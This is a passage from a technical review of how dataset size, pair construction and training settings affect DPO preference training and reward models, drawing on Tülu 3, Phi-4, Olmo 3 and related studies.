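Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found a similar threshold. In more than 1,000 training runs, they divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO, counting each as one example. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew larger, the best mixtures contained more preference pairs. On summarization, helpfulness and school mathematics, a mixture of 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs did as well as one of 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs.

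A few hundred pairs can therefore be too few for DPO to show any benefit, at least when the model has had little SFT. This may not apply to models that have already had extensive instruction tuning, such as OpenHermes, which Capybara's few thousand pairs were enough to improve.

Adding preference pairs can also lower quality, depending on where the labels come from. Banerjee and colleagues tried SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. Adding more of it either made no difference or made the models worse, and all three ended up below their untrained baselines. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not fix the problem. Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments differ from an assistant's answers, so more pairs would push the model further towards the wrong style.

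### New prompts and repeated prompts

While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tested whether the number of distinct prompts itself matters. They trained on increasingly large sets in which every pair had a different prompt, and scores rose on several benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. They took this as a reason to build final datasets of more than 270,000 pairs, several times the size of binarized UltraFeedback.

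By contrast, their sixfold expansion of UltraFeedback, which added no new prompts, did not improve the average score, and scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval, GSM8K and DROP, a reading-comprehension test. If the number of epochs was constant, the expanded set also gave the model six times as many updates without raising the average, so longer training is unlikely to explain the gains from new prompts.

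A second pair on an old prompt adds less information partly because of how DPO represents preferences. Four answers form six pairs, but each answer has a single implicit reward, so three differences determine the other three. If the model has learned to put A ahead of B by βm = 2, and B ahead of C by the same amount, it already puts A ahead of C by 4, so the A–C pair has a gradient weight below 0.02. In UltraFeedback, the extra pairs also contain no new judgements, since all six labels follow from the four scores GPT-4 assigned.

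Pairs on the same prompt also share a topic, a level of difficulty and any misunderstanding the judge may have had. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household. If each of n prompts has k pairs, and the useful signals in any two pairs on the same prompt have correlation ρ, the data are worth about as much as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

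pairs on separate prompts. With 64,000 prompts, six pairs each and ρ at 0.5, that comes to about 110,000 pairs instead of 384,000. At ρ = 0.8 it is 77,000. Nobody has measured ρ for preference data, and these values only show how quickly the benefit can shrink.

The Tülu 3 comparison probably changed the quality of the pairs as well as their number. If the dataset includes all six pairs of a prompt's four answers, the best answer is no longer always the chosen one. It is chosen in three pairs, the second-best in two and the third-best in one. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers matters a great deal for chat, so weaker chosen answers could have cancelled a modest benefit from the extra pairs.

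New prompts do not guarantee an improvement either. Lambert and colleagues added 82,783 pairs to their best mix for the 8-billion-parameter model, using unused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The average score fell from 62.3 to 61.6, a difference small enough to be noise, but there was no visible gain. They left these pairs out of the smaller model's final mix and included them in the 70-billion-parameter model's. In another test, prompts that had not been used in SFT worked slightly better than prompts that had, though the best mix contained both.

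*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast on a smaller scale, in a small model trained to write sonnets. Training on 65 pairs with unseen prompts raised the model's score by 0.28 on chrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with a reference text. Training on 325 pairs from only 65 prompts brought no gain over SFT. These results are only suggestive, because there were few examples and the differences were small.

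### Drawing more answers for each prompt

The evidence against repeated prompts comes from recombining old answers, and writing new ones can have a different effect. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared many prompts with two answers each against fewer prompts with three or four, keeping the total number of answers fixed. The experiments used SFT and a ranking method called PRO rather than DPO. Training ran for 4,000 steps at every dataset size, so the effect of more data was not confounded with longer training, as it usually is. A reward model scored the results.

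LLaMA-7B trained with PRO reached an average reward of 55.2 on 24,000 prompts with two answers each, and 57.5 on 12,000 prompts with four answers each. The smaller OPT-1.3B improved from 53.8 to 55.3 in the same comparison. Training on more answers for fewer prompts also did better when GPT-4 was the judge.

Better top answers probably account for part of this advantage, since the best of four candidates is likely to be better than the best of two. SFT, which learns only from the top answer, also improved with LLaMA-7B, from 54.6 to 56.1. The two results are compatible because this experiment added new answers with new scores, whereas the Tülu 3 team reused existing answers.

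In the same experiments, Song, Yu and colleagues varied the number of prompts used for PRO training while keeping the number of steps fixed. With two answers per prompt, OPT-1.3B scored 47.6 after training on 1,500 prompts, 50.1 on 3,000, 52.8 on 12,000 and 53.8 on 24,000. Returns diminished, with a doubling of the data adding 2.5 points at the low end and 1.0 at the high end. LLaMA-7B started higher and gained less, going from 53.2 to 55.2 over the same range, though they ran it with only one seed.

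Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested many more answers per prompt, this time with DPO. They had four models, two based on Llama and two on Mistral, write up to 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and up to 400 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. The number of pairs stayed at one per prompt as the number of answers grew.

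Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 23.8% before DPO. DPO raised it to 31.9% with pairs built from two answers and 45.2% with five. The gains then stopped, with win rates of 46.9% at 20 answers, 43.0% at 60 and 42.0% at 400. The drop from the peak is about 5 points, close to the smallest difference that AlpacaEval's 805 prompts can detect. The other three models didn't improve consistently either, which makes a problem with the pairing rule more likely.

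The problem was the rejected answer. Xiao and colleagues used the best of 400 answers as the chosen one and varied where the rejected answer fell in the distribution of scores for its prompt.

| Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
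| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

They recommend using the answer two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one, but answers from that point up to the mean worked about equally well. The model did badly only when the rejected answer was the worst one or nearly as good as the chosen one.

They attribute the poor results from using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one to overfitting. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers produced the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst answers grows from about 2.3 standard deviations with five answers to 5.9 with 400. The model learns to separate such answers easily, and the pair then contributes little to the gradient. The gap can't be the whole explanation, because raising the rejected answer to two standard deviations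 below the mean still leaves a gap of about 5. The lowest-scoring answer out of 400 may be bad in some unusual way, so learning to avoid it teaches the model little about how a good answer differs from an ordinary one.

A rule that needs less compute also restored the benefit of drawing more answers. Xiao and colleagues used the best of all the answers as the chosen one and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. Win rates then rose steadily for all four models as the number of answers grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gains were specific to chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.9 on GSM8K with five answers and 77.3 with 200, and its scores on three other academic benchmarks hardly changed.

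### How the choice of answers changes the curve

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) plotted scores against the number of preference pairs for different ways of choosing the two answers in each pair. They collected answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and used a large Qwen model as the judge. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on growing numbers of pairs and averaged its scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, a test of instruction-following. They found that scores varied by less than a point between seeds, and they treat differences of at least 0.8 points as significant.

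Their two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, train a reward model as the labels come in and use its predictions and uncertainty to pick one answer that is probably good and one that is probably bad. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 pairs of randomly chosen answers, or on 60,000 built by UltraFeedback's rule, which pairs the best of four answers with a random one of the other three. On the full set, DRTS raised the average by 12.7 points over the SFT model, compared with 4.6 for random pairs and 3.6 for UltraFeedback's rule. Much of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 8.3 points for DRTS and 3.6 for random pairs.

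The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers seems to explain most of the difference. On the judge's five-point scale, the chosen and rejected answers averaged 4.75 and 1.97 with DRTS, and 4.52 and 3.56 with random pairs. An older method that looks for two strong answers had the highest average for chosen answers, 4.86, but its rejected answers averaged 4.58 and the model gained only 2.3 points. These results seem to conflict with the finding by Pan and colleagues that widening the gap adds little once the chosen answer is fixed. A possible reason is that their pairs already had a clear gap, while some of these had almost none. Xiao and colleagues also found that the win rate collapsed when the two answers were close in score.

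Pairing the best of the 30 answers with the worst worked well here, gaining 11.1 points, even though the same rule had failed with hundreds of answers from a single model. The worst answer from a pool of different models may be a more typical weak answer than the worst of 400 attempts by one model. However, this rule requires the judge to score all 30 answers to each prompt. DRTS and DeltaUCB need only two judged answers per prompt, though all 30 models still have to write one.

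Melikidze and colleagues also tested larger collections of prompts. One combined UltraFeedback with 80,000 prompts from Skywork, a dataset for training reward models, and another consisted of the 272,000 prompts in the smaller Tülu 3 mix. The table gives the average gain over the SFT model, in points.

| How the two answers were chosen | 60,000 prompts | 140,000 prompts | 272,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
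| At random | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Best of four and a random other | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 10.5 | 11.4 |

More than quadrupling the number of prompts added at most 2.7 points, and the two active methods did best with the smallest collection. Switching from random pairs to the best and worst of 30 added 6.5 points or more at every size. These results temper the Tülu 3 finding on distinct prompts but do not contradict it outright. The prompts differ between columns, and Melikidze and colleagues tuned their training settings on UltraFeedback. With three epochs and a batch size of 32, the model received about 25,500 updates on the largest collection and 5,600 on the smallest. Settings that suit the shorter run may be too aggressive for the longer one.

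The low plateau for random pairs is partly due to the training method. On the same UltraFeedback prompts, random pairs raised the average by 4.6 points with DPO, 12.3 with a related method called IPO, and 16.6 with SimPO, which drops the reference model from the loss. Most of the additional gain was on AlpacaEval 2, and IPO and SimPO both lowered the IFEval score. The random pairs evidently contained information about chat that DPO did not use at these settings, so a flat DPO curve does not show that training has extracted everything useful from the data.

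## Evidence from several hundred thousand pairs to millions

The largest measured curves reach about 272,000 distinct prompts. No published experiment appears to train the same model with DPO on 300,000, one million and three million comparable pairs. The evidence for this range is indirect and comes from released models, whose developers each chose one dataset size, and from reward models, which researchers have trained on tens of millions of pairs.

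### Set sizes in released models

Most published DPO sets contain between 100,000 and 350,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model family with separate versions for long reasoning (Think) and ordinary chat (Instruct). *Jais 2* (2026) covers Arabic-centred models, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers open multimodal ones. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese and English model with 1.9 billion parameters. It compares the model mainly with others from 2023 and 2024, so the recipe may be older than the report. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, reports by far the largest number of pairs.

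| Model | Published | Pairs used for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | November 2024 | 271,409 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | November 2024 | 334,302 |
| Phi-4, first stage | December 2024 | about 250,000 |
| Phi-4, second stage | December 2024 | about 850,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think | December 2025 | 200,000 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | December 2025 | about 260,000 |
| Index-1.9B-Chat | July 2026 | over 100,000 |
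| Jais 2 | August 2026 | over 200,000 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | October 2026 | 245,898 |

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports the size of its preference set in tokens rather than pairs. The set has roughly one billion tokens and was used with APO, a variant of DPO. At 2,000 tokens per pair, that would be 500,000 pairs, but many of the answers include long reasoning, so the true number could be much lower.

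These figures show what each team chose, but not whether a smaller set would have done worse or a larger one would have brought no gain. The lack of growth since 2024 is also weak evidence of saturation, because a static set is often only part of the preference training. Apertus 1.5, for example, then went through online DPO, which replaces the stored answers with new ones that the model writes as it trains.

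### Phi-4's preference data

Phi-4 comes closest to a direct test of a very large preference set, because its developers measured the model after each DPO stage and also trained a version without the first stage.

In the first stage, the chosen and rejected answers were single tokens. The developers took questions with checkable answers, more than half of them multiple-choice and most of the rest in maths or coding. They estimated the chance of success at different points in a solution by sampling many continuations from each point and measuring the share that ended correctly. They then searched smaller and smaller pieces of the solution for individual tokens that changed this chance sharply. For each such token, the prompt was the question plus the solution up to that point, the chosen answer was a token that raised the chance of success, and the rejected answer was one that lowered it.

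The rejected token can be a valid step. In one example, the model could clear the fractions from an equation in two valid ways, but it was more likely to finish correctly with one of them. A pair of full-length solutions would have obscured this difference with hundreds of other tokens, including some in the chosen solution that made success less likely.

The second stage used full-length answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself. GPT-4o scored the answers for accuracy, style and detail. Three answers to a prompt can form up to three pairs, so this set may contain far fewer distinct prompts than pairs. The next table shows scores on five of the twelve benchmarks and the average of all twelve. Arena Hard is a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

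| Benchmark | SFT | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| Average of twelve | 63.7 | 67.2 | 65.5 | 67.6 |

The smaller set raised the average by 3.4 points and the larger one by 1.8. Much of the difference comes from DROP, where the score fell by 11 points in the second stage. Without that benchmark, the gains are 3.5 and 2.9, so the smaller set still did slightly better with less than a third as many pairs. The larger set brought further gains after the smaller one, including 8.9 points on Arena Hard, so a model can still improve at chat after 250,000 pairs of another kind. The developers do not report training on a fraction of the 850,000 pairs, so it is unclear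 how many were needed. The first 100,000 might have produced most of the gain.

### Reward models trained on millions of pairs

A reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the model's scores for the two answers in place of the implicit rewards. Reward models can therefore show how much more there is to learn as the number of pairs grows, even though they don't generate text.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose modestly as the training data grew. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had the largest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling, and the larger models gained less than the small ones. On RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models rank answers correctly in chat, safety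 and reasoning, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave a better RewardBench score than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an older set of human comparisons. However, Shen and colleagues note that the Llama 2 team found that accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples.

The forum-trained reward models of Wang and colleagues kept getting better at spotting deliberate flaws but not at predicting subjective preferences. On six tests with verifiable answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones such as GPQA, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The source of the pairs also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, compared with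 77.0 for the same number from Reddit and 69.0 for Quora.

Much of the later training reduced the model's preference for long answers. Early on, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Accuracy then held steady on pairs where the chosen answer was longer, and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs where it was shorter.

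This affected chat scores. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each benchmark prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, AlpacaEval results peaked at 600,000 pairs, while Arena Hard results improved until 10 million. The picked answers became shorter as training went on, and Arena Hard, unlike AlpacaEval, instructs its judge to value concise answers. The same reward model can therefore appear to stop improving at very different numbers of pairs, depending on what the judge rewards.

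The forum pairs also helped less when the model was trained on more preference data from elsewhere. Starting from the forum-trained model instead of an ordinary one raised the Arena Hard score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model by 4.4 points when the remaining training used 7,000 pairs, and by 2.2 points when it used 800,000. The smaller and larger sets came from different sources, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

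In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million of these without checking the labels brought almost no gain over a model trained on the initial 80,000 or so. A reward model trained on a pool of popular public datasets averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for one trained on the best single dataset.

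More pairs did help once the researchers cleaned the labels. Human annotators first checked a small set, using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked ones as examples in the prompt. Each round focused on the kinds of pairs that the current reward model got wrong. The following table shows the average benchmark score as the dataset grew over eight rounds to fewer than a million pairs.

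| Treatment of the labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Reward models trained on the cleaned data then filtered the tens of millions of remaining pairs automatically, which brought the largest gains. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6 and improved scores on all seven benchmarks. The score for predicting real users' preferences rose from 77.3 to 79.8, so the flat trend that Wang and colleagues saw on subjective tests is not a general limit and may instead reflect what StackExchange voters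 value.

Returns still diminished steeply. In a run on an earlier set of 16 million pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model needed only 290,000 pairs, about the size of a typical DPO set, to overtake the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### From reward models to DPO

Better reward models can produce better chat models through reinforcement learning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used their reward model to train a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the Llama model's average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 after SFT to 40.9. When they used their previous reward model of the same size, the average fell to 31.6.

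DPO on the same pairs might not bring the same benefit. In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on millions of pairs scores the text the chat model writes, whereas DPO trains the chat model only on the answers in its dataset. The Mistral experiments with different values of β showed that a model can get better at ranking answers while its win rate falls.

A reward model is also separate from the model that writes, so training it heavily can't directly damage the writing. In DPO, the same parameters do both jobs, so the number of updates matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used batches of 10,240 pairs, so their 26 million pairs took about 2,540 updates, close to the 2,610 in the larger Tülu 3 run. With that run's batch size of 128, DPO on 26 million pairs would take more than 200,000 updates. Larger batches might avoid this problem, but nobody appears to have tested DPO at this scale.

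Ranking accuracy can also miss differences that affect DPO. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, but the predicted probability that the chosen answer would win moved towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, whereas in DPO the size of the margin determines how likely the model is to write each answer. Cleaner labels could therefore change the model's behaviour even where accuracy barely changes.

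Millions of preference pairs may be more useful to DPO indirectly. A team can train a reward model on them, then use it to label a much smaller set of on-policy pairs. Meng et al. and Xiao et al. both used reward models this way, but neither study varied the amount of data used to train the reward model.

### Training and labelling costs

Compute is a small part of the cost of training a small model on a large preference set. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 run took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours for 271,409 pairs. At that rate, a million pairs would take about 295 GPU-hours. The 70-billion-parameter run took 19 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 3,640 GPU-hours per million pairs. The table uses an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour and the data costs estimated by Banerjee and colleagues and by Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

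| Item | Cost per pair | Cost per million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO training, 8 billion parameters | $0.0009 | $900 |
| DPO training, 70 billion parameters | $0.011 | $11,000 |
| Synthetic answers and labels | $0.01–0.02 | $10,000–20,000 |
| Human labels with AI tools, on existing answers | $0.10–0.70 | $100,000–700,000 |
| Human-labelled pairs (HelpSteer3) | $1.30 | $1.3 million |

For the smaller model, even the cheapest synthetic pairs cost at least ten times as much as one pass of training on them. For the larger model, the two costs are similar. Finding good settings also takes several runs, and ten runs of the smaller model would cost about $9,000. Longer answers would increase both costs, since the Tülu 3 runs cut text off at 2,048 tokens.

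Human labelling also takes time. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on Skywork-Reward-V2, and together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At 3,000 a week, a million labels would take more than six years.

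## Why more pairs can make a model worse

*Olmo 3* reports that adding preference pairs improved its chat model only up to a point, which differed between tests. In each pair, a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, had not levelled off by then. Early experiments with pairs labelled by a GPT judge showed similar trends.

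The team therefore tuned dataset size together with the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. The final 7-billion-parameter Instruct model used about 260,000 pairs, far more than the number at which AlpacaEval scores peaked in the sweep. However, its data combined several kinds of pairs, and the team had limited the difference in length between the two answers in some of them. The team also compared candidate models on a broad set of benchmarks and by reading their answers. The range of 75,000 to 100,000 pairs comes from one kind of pair and two tests, so it is not a general limit for DPO.

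### How extra pairs move the model further

In one epoch at a batch size of 128, 100,000 pairs give about 780 updates and 260,000 give about 2,030. The learning rate usually rises briefly to a peak and then falls in a straight line to zero, so the sum of the learning rates over all updates is about half the peak rate times the number of updates. At the same peak rate, going from 100,000 to 260,000 pairs multiplies this sum by 2.6. The model may not move 2.6 times as far, because some updates cancel out, but it will usually end up further from the reference model.

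Pairs that the model already ranks well get less weight in the gradient, but this movement slows by less than the weight falls. DPO runs commonly use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If all the gradients shrink together, Adam partly compensates, and the model keeps moving.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how this movement affects quality. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence from the reference model increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses, a decline called over-optimization. With a weak penalty, most runs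 of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of training and got worse over the rest. Each run passed through the data only once, so repeated pairs did not cause the decline.

For the similar rise and fall with reward models, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in reward with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula also fitted the win rates of DPO and the two related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are better evidence for a rise and fall than for this exact formula.

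### Why the loss allows quality to fall

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowers the rejected answer's by 10. The margin m is then 20 and the loss is 0.13. Lowering the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30 gives the same margin and loss, but the chosen answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely, and the probability lost by both answers goes to text that is not in the pair.

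Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of where that probability can go. A dataset has two pairs, one with A preferred to B and the other with B preferred to A, and the model can also answer C. A model that splits its probability equally between A and B minimises the loss, but so does one that always answers C, which appears in no pair. Real datasets contain many more comparisons, but they still cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Training with each of the three losses shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

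Some fall in the probability of the chosen answers is normal. The SFT stage has often trained the model on those same answers, so they resemble samples from the reference model. Averaged over such samples, the log ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

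A KL divergence cannot be negative, so this average starts at zero and falls as soon as the model's answers change. In the Pythia experiments, win rates improved at first as the chosen answers became less likely, then dropped once the probability of those answers had fallen past a certain point. A falling probability therefore does not by itself mean that training has failed, and it does not show when to stop training.

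The usual training metrics do not reliably show whether a model has got worse. In the Pythia experiments, models of the same size that ranked more pairs correctly did not write better summaries. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained newer models, Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 258,622 of Olmo 3's preference pairs. They varied the learning rate and β and scored the results on eleven benchmarks. On average, the settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs gave a model about halfway between the best and worst in the grid of settings.

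Ranking accuracy on the training pairs predicted the overall score well for the two smallest models, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 1.00 when β was held constant. For the three larger models, the correlations were between −0.40 and 0.11.

### Length

In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs from the large and small Qwen models, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For pairs labelled by the GPT judge, the figure was 538 tokens. Larger models tend to write more, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Olmo 3* reports that models often learn this difference in length along with real differences in quality, and their answers become much longer.

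DPO can push such a pattern far beyond anything in the data. The pairing of a stronger and a weaker model comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which also reports an experiment on bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
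| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings, whereas DPO kept pushing it to add more, even past three, until it turned almost every word into a heading. The same could happen with length, and each further update could strengthen the tendency. Geng and colleagues did not plot headings against the number of pairs, so their experiment shows how far DPO can exaggerate a pattern but not how quickly.

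Longer answers may help explain why scores on different tests in the Olmo 3 sweep peaked at different dataset sizes. Writing out more steps helps with competition mathematics, while the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval removes much of the benefit of writing more. Answer length can't be the full explanation, because ZebraLogic also tests reasoning, and its scores peaked at about the same dataset size as AlpacaEval's.

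The Olmo team responded by limiting the difference in length between the two answers in each chat and multi-turn pair to 100 tokens. This lowered scores on AIME and MATH after DPO, but people testing the models almost always preferred the one with shorter answers. That model also performed better after reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team suggests that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in that stage.

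Controlling length does not remove over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and its win rate still rose and then fell, possibly more sharply. They also found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and when the KL penalty was stronger. Raising β to limit drift could therefore make a model rely more on length, perhaps because length is one of the easiest differences to learn when the model can change only a little.

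### How the learning rate and β shift the peak size

The same pairs can improve a model or damage it, depending on the training settings. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the best settings raised the 4-billion-parameter model's Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons, by 176 points over the SFT model. The worst settings left it about 119 points below the SFT model, which means the SFT model would win about two-thirds of comparisons between them. Both models had trained on the full 258,622 pairs. A team that compared dataset sizes using the worst settings could have concluded that large datasets are harmful.

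The researchers then repeated nine combinations of learning rate and β on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same SFT models. One epoch took about 2,031 updates on the Olmo 3 pairs and 469 on UltraFeedback. The table shows the combination with the best average score across all eleven benchmarks. The last column shows how well the best Olmo 3 settings did on UltraFeedback, where 0 means as good as the best of the nine combinations and 1 means as bad as the worst.

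| Qwen3 model | Best on Olmo 3 pairs (learning rate, β) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, β) | Loss from reusing Olmo 3 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

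For the two largest models, each dataset's best settings were the other's worst. Training on the larger dataset took about 4.3 times as many updates, and its best learning rate was a quarter as high. Multiplying the best learning rate by the number of updates gives about 0.0020 for the Olmo 3 pairs and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback. The two products would be similar if results are best once training has moved the model a certain total amount, however many pairs that takes. Halving the learning rate would then roughly double the number of pairs at which quality peaks.

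The match could also be a coincidence. The two datasets differ in content as well as size, and each combination had only one training run. The best learning rate on UltraFeedback was the highest one tested, so the true optimum may be higher. The longer run also did best with a weaker β penalty, when it should have needed a stronger one if drift were the only problem. A direct test would measure the peak size at several learning rates within one dataset.

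The best learning rate also depended on the test. When Mahadik and colleagues used a wider grid on the Olmo 3 pairs, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models did best on chat at 4 × 10⁻⁷ and best at 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the other benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics, science and common sense. Chat quality may therefore peak after less total movement than some other skills, which would fit the earlier AlpacaEval peak in the Olmo 3 sweep. Skills within reasoning can also differ, as the results for ZebraLogic and AIME did.

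The number of pairs at which quality peaks in a small model may not apply to a large one. In the Pythia experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. The larger Qwen3 models, however, needed a lower learning rate for chat, with the best rate falling from 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.6 billion parameters to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 4 billion and above. The two sets of experiments used different model families, tasks and settings, and neither gives a rule for predicting the peak from the number of parameters.

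### When a small dataset does the damage

The opposite happened in an experiment with simulated traffic, where a small preference set made the model worse and a larger one improved it. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, trained a model with only 1 million parameters to predict how cars, pedestrians and other road users would move over eight seconds. The model generates movements one token at a time, like a language model, and their loss is closely related to DPO's.

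The researchers built preference pairs without human labels. For each recorded traffic scene, the model generated 64 possible continuations. The researchers ranked these by how closely they matched what really happened, using features such as collisions, speed and distance from the edge of the road. They then paired each of the 16 closest continuations with one of the 16 furthest. Training on these 16 pairs per scene raised the model's realism score from 0.721 to 0.739.

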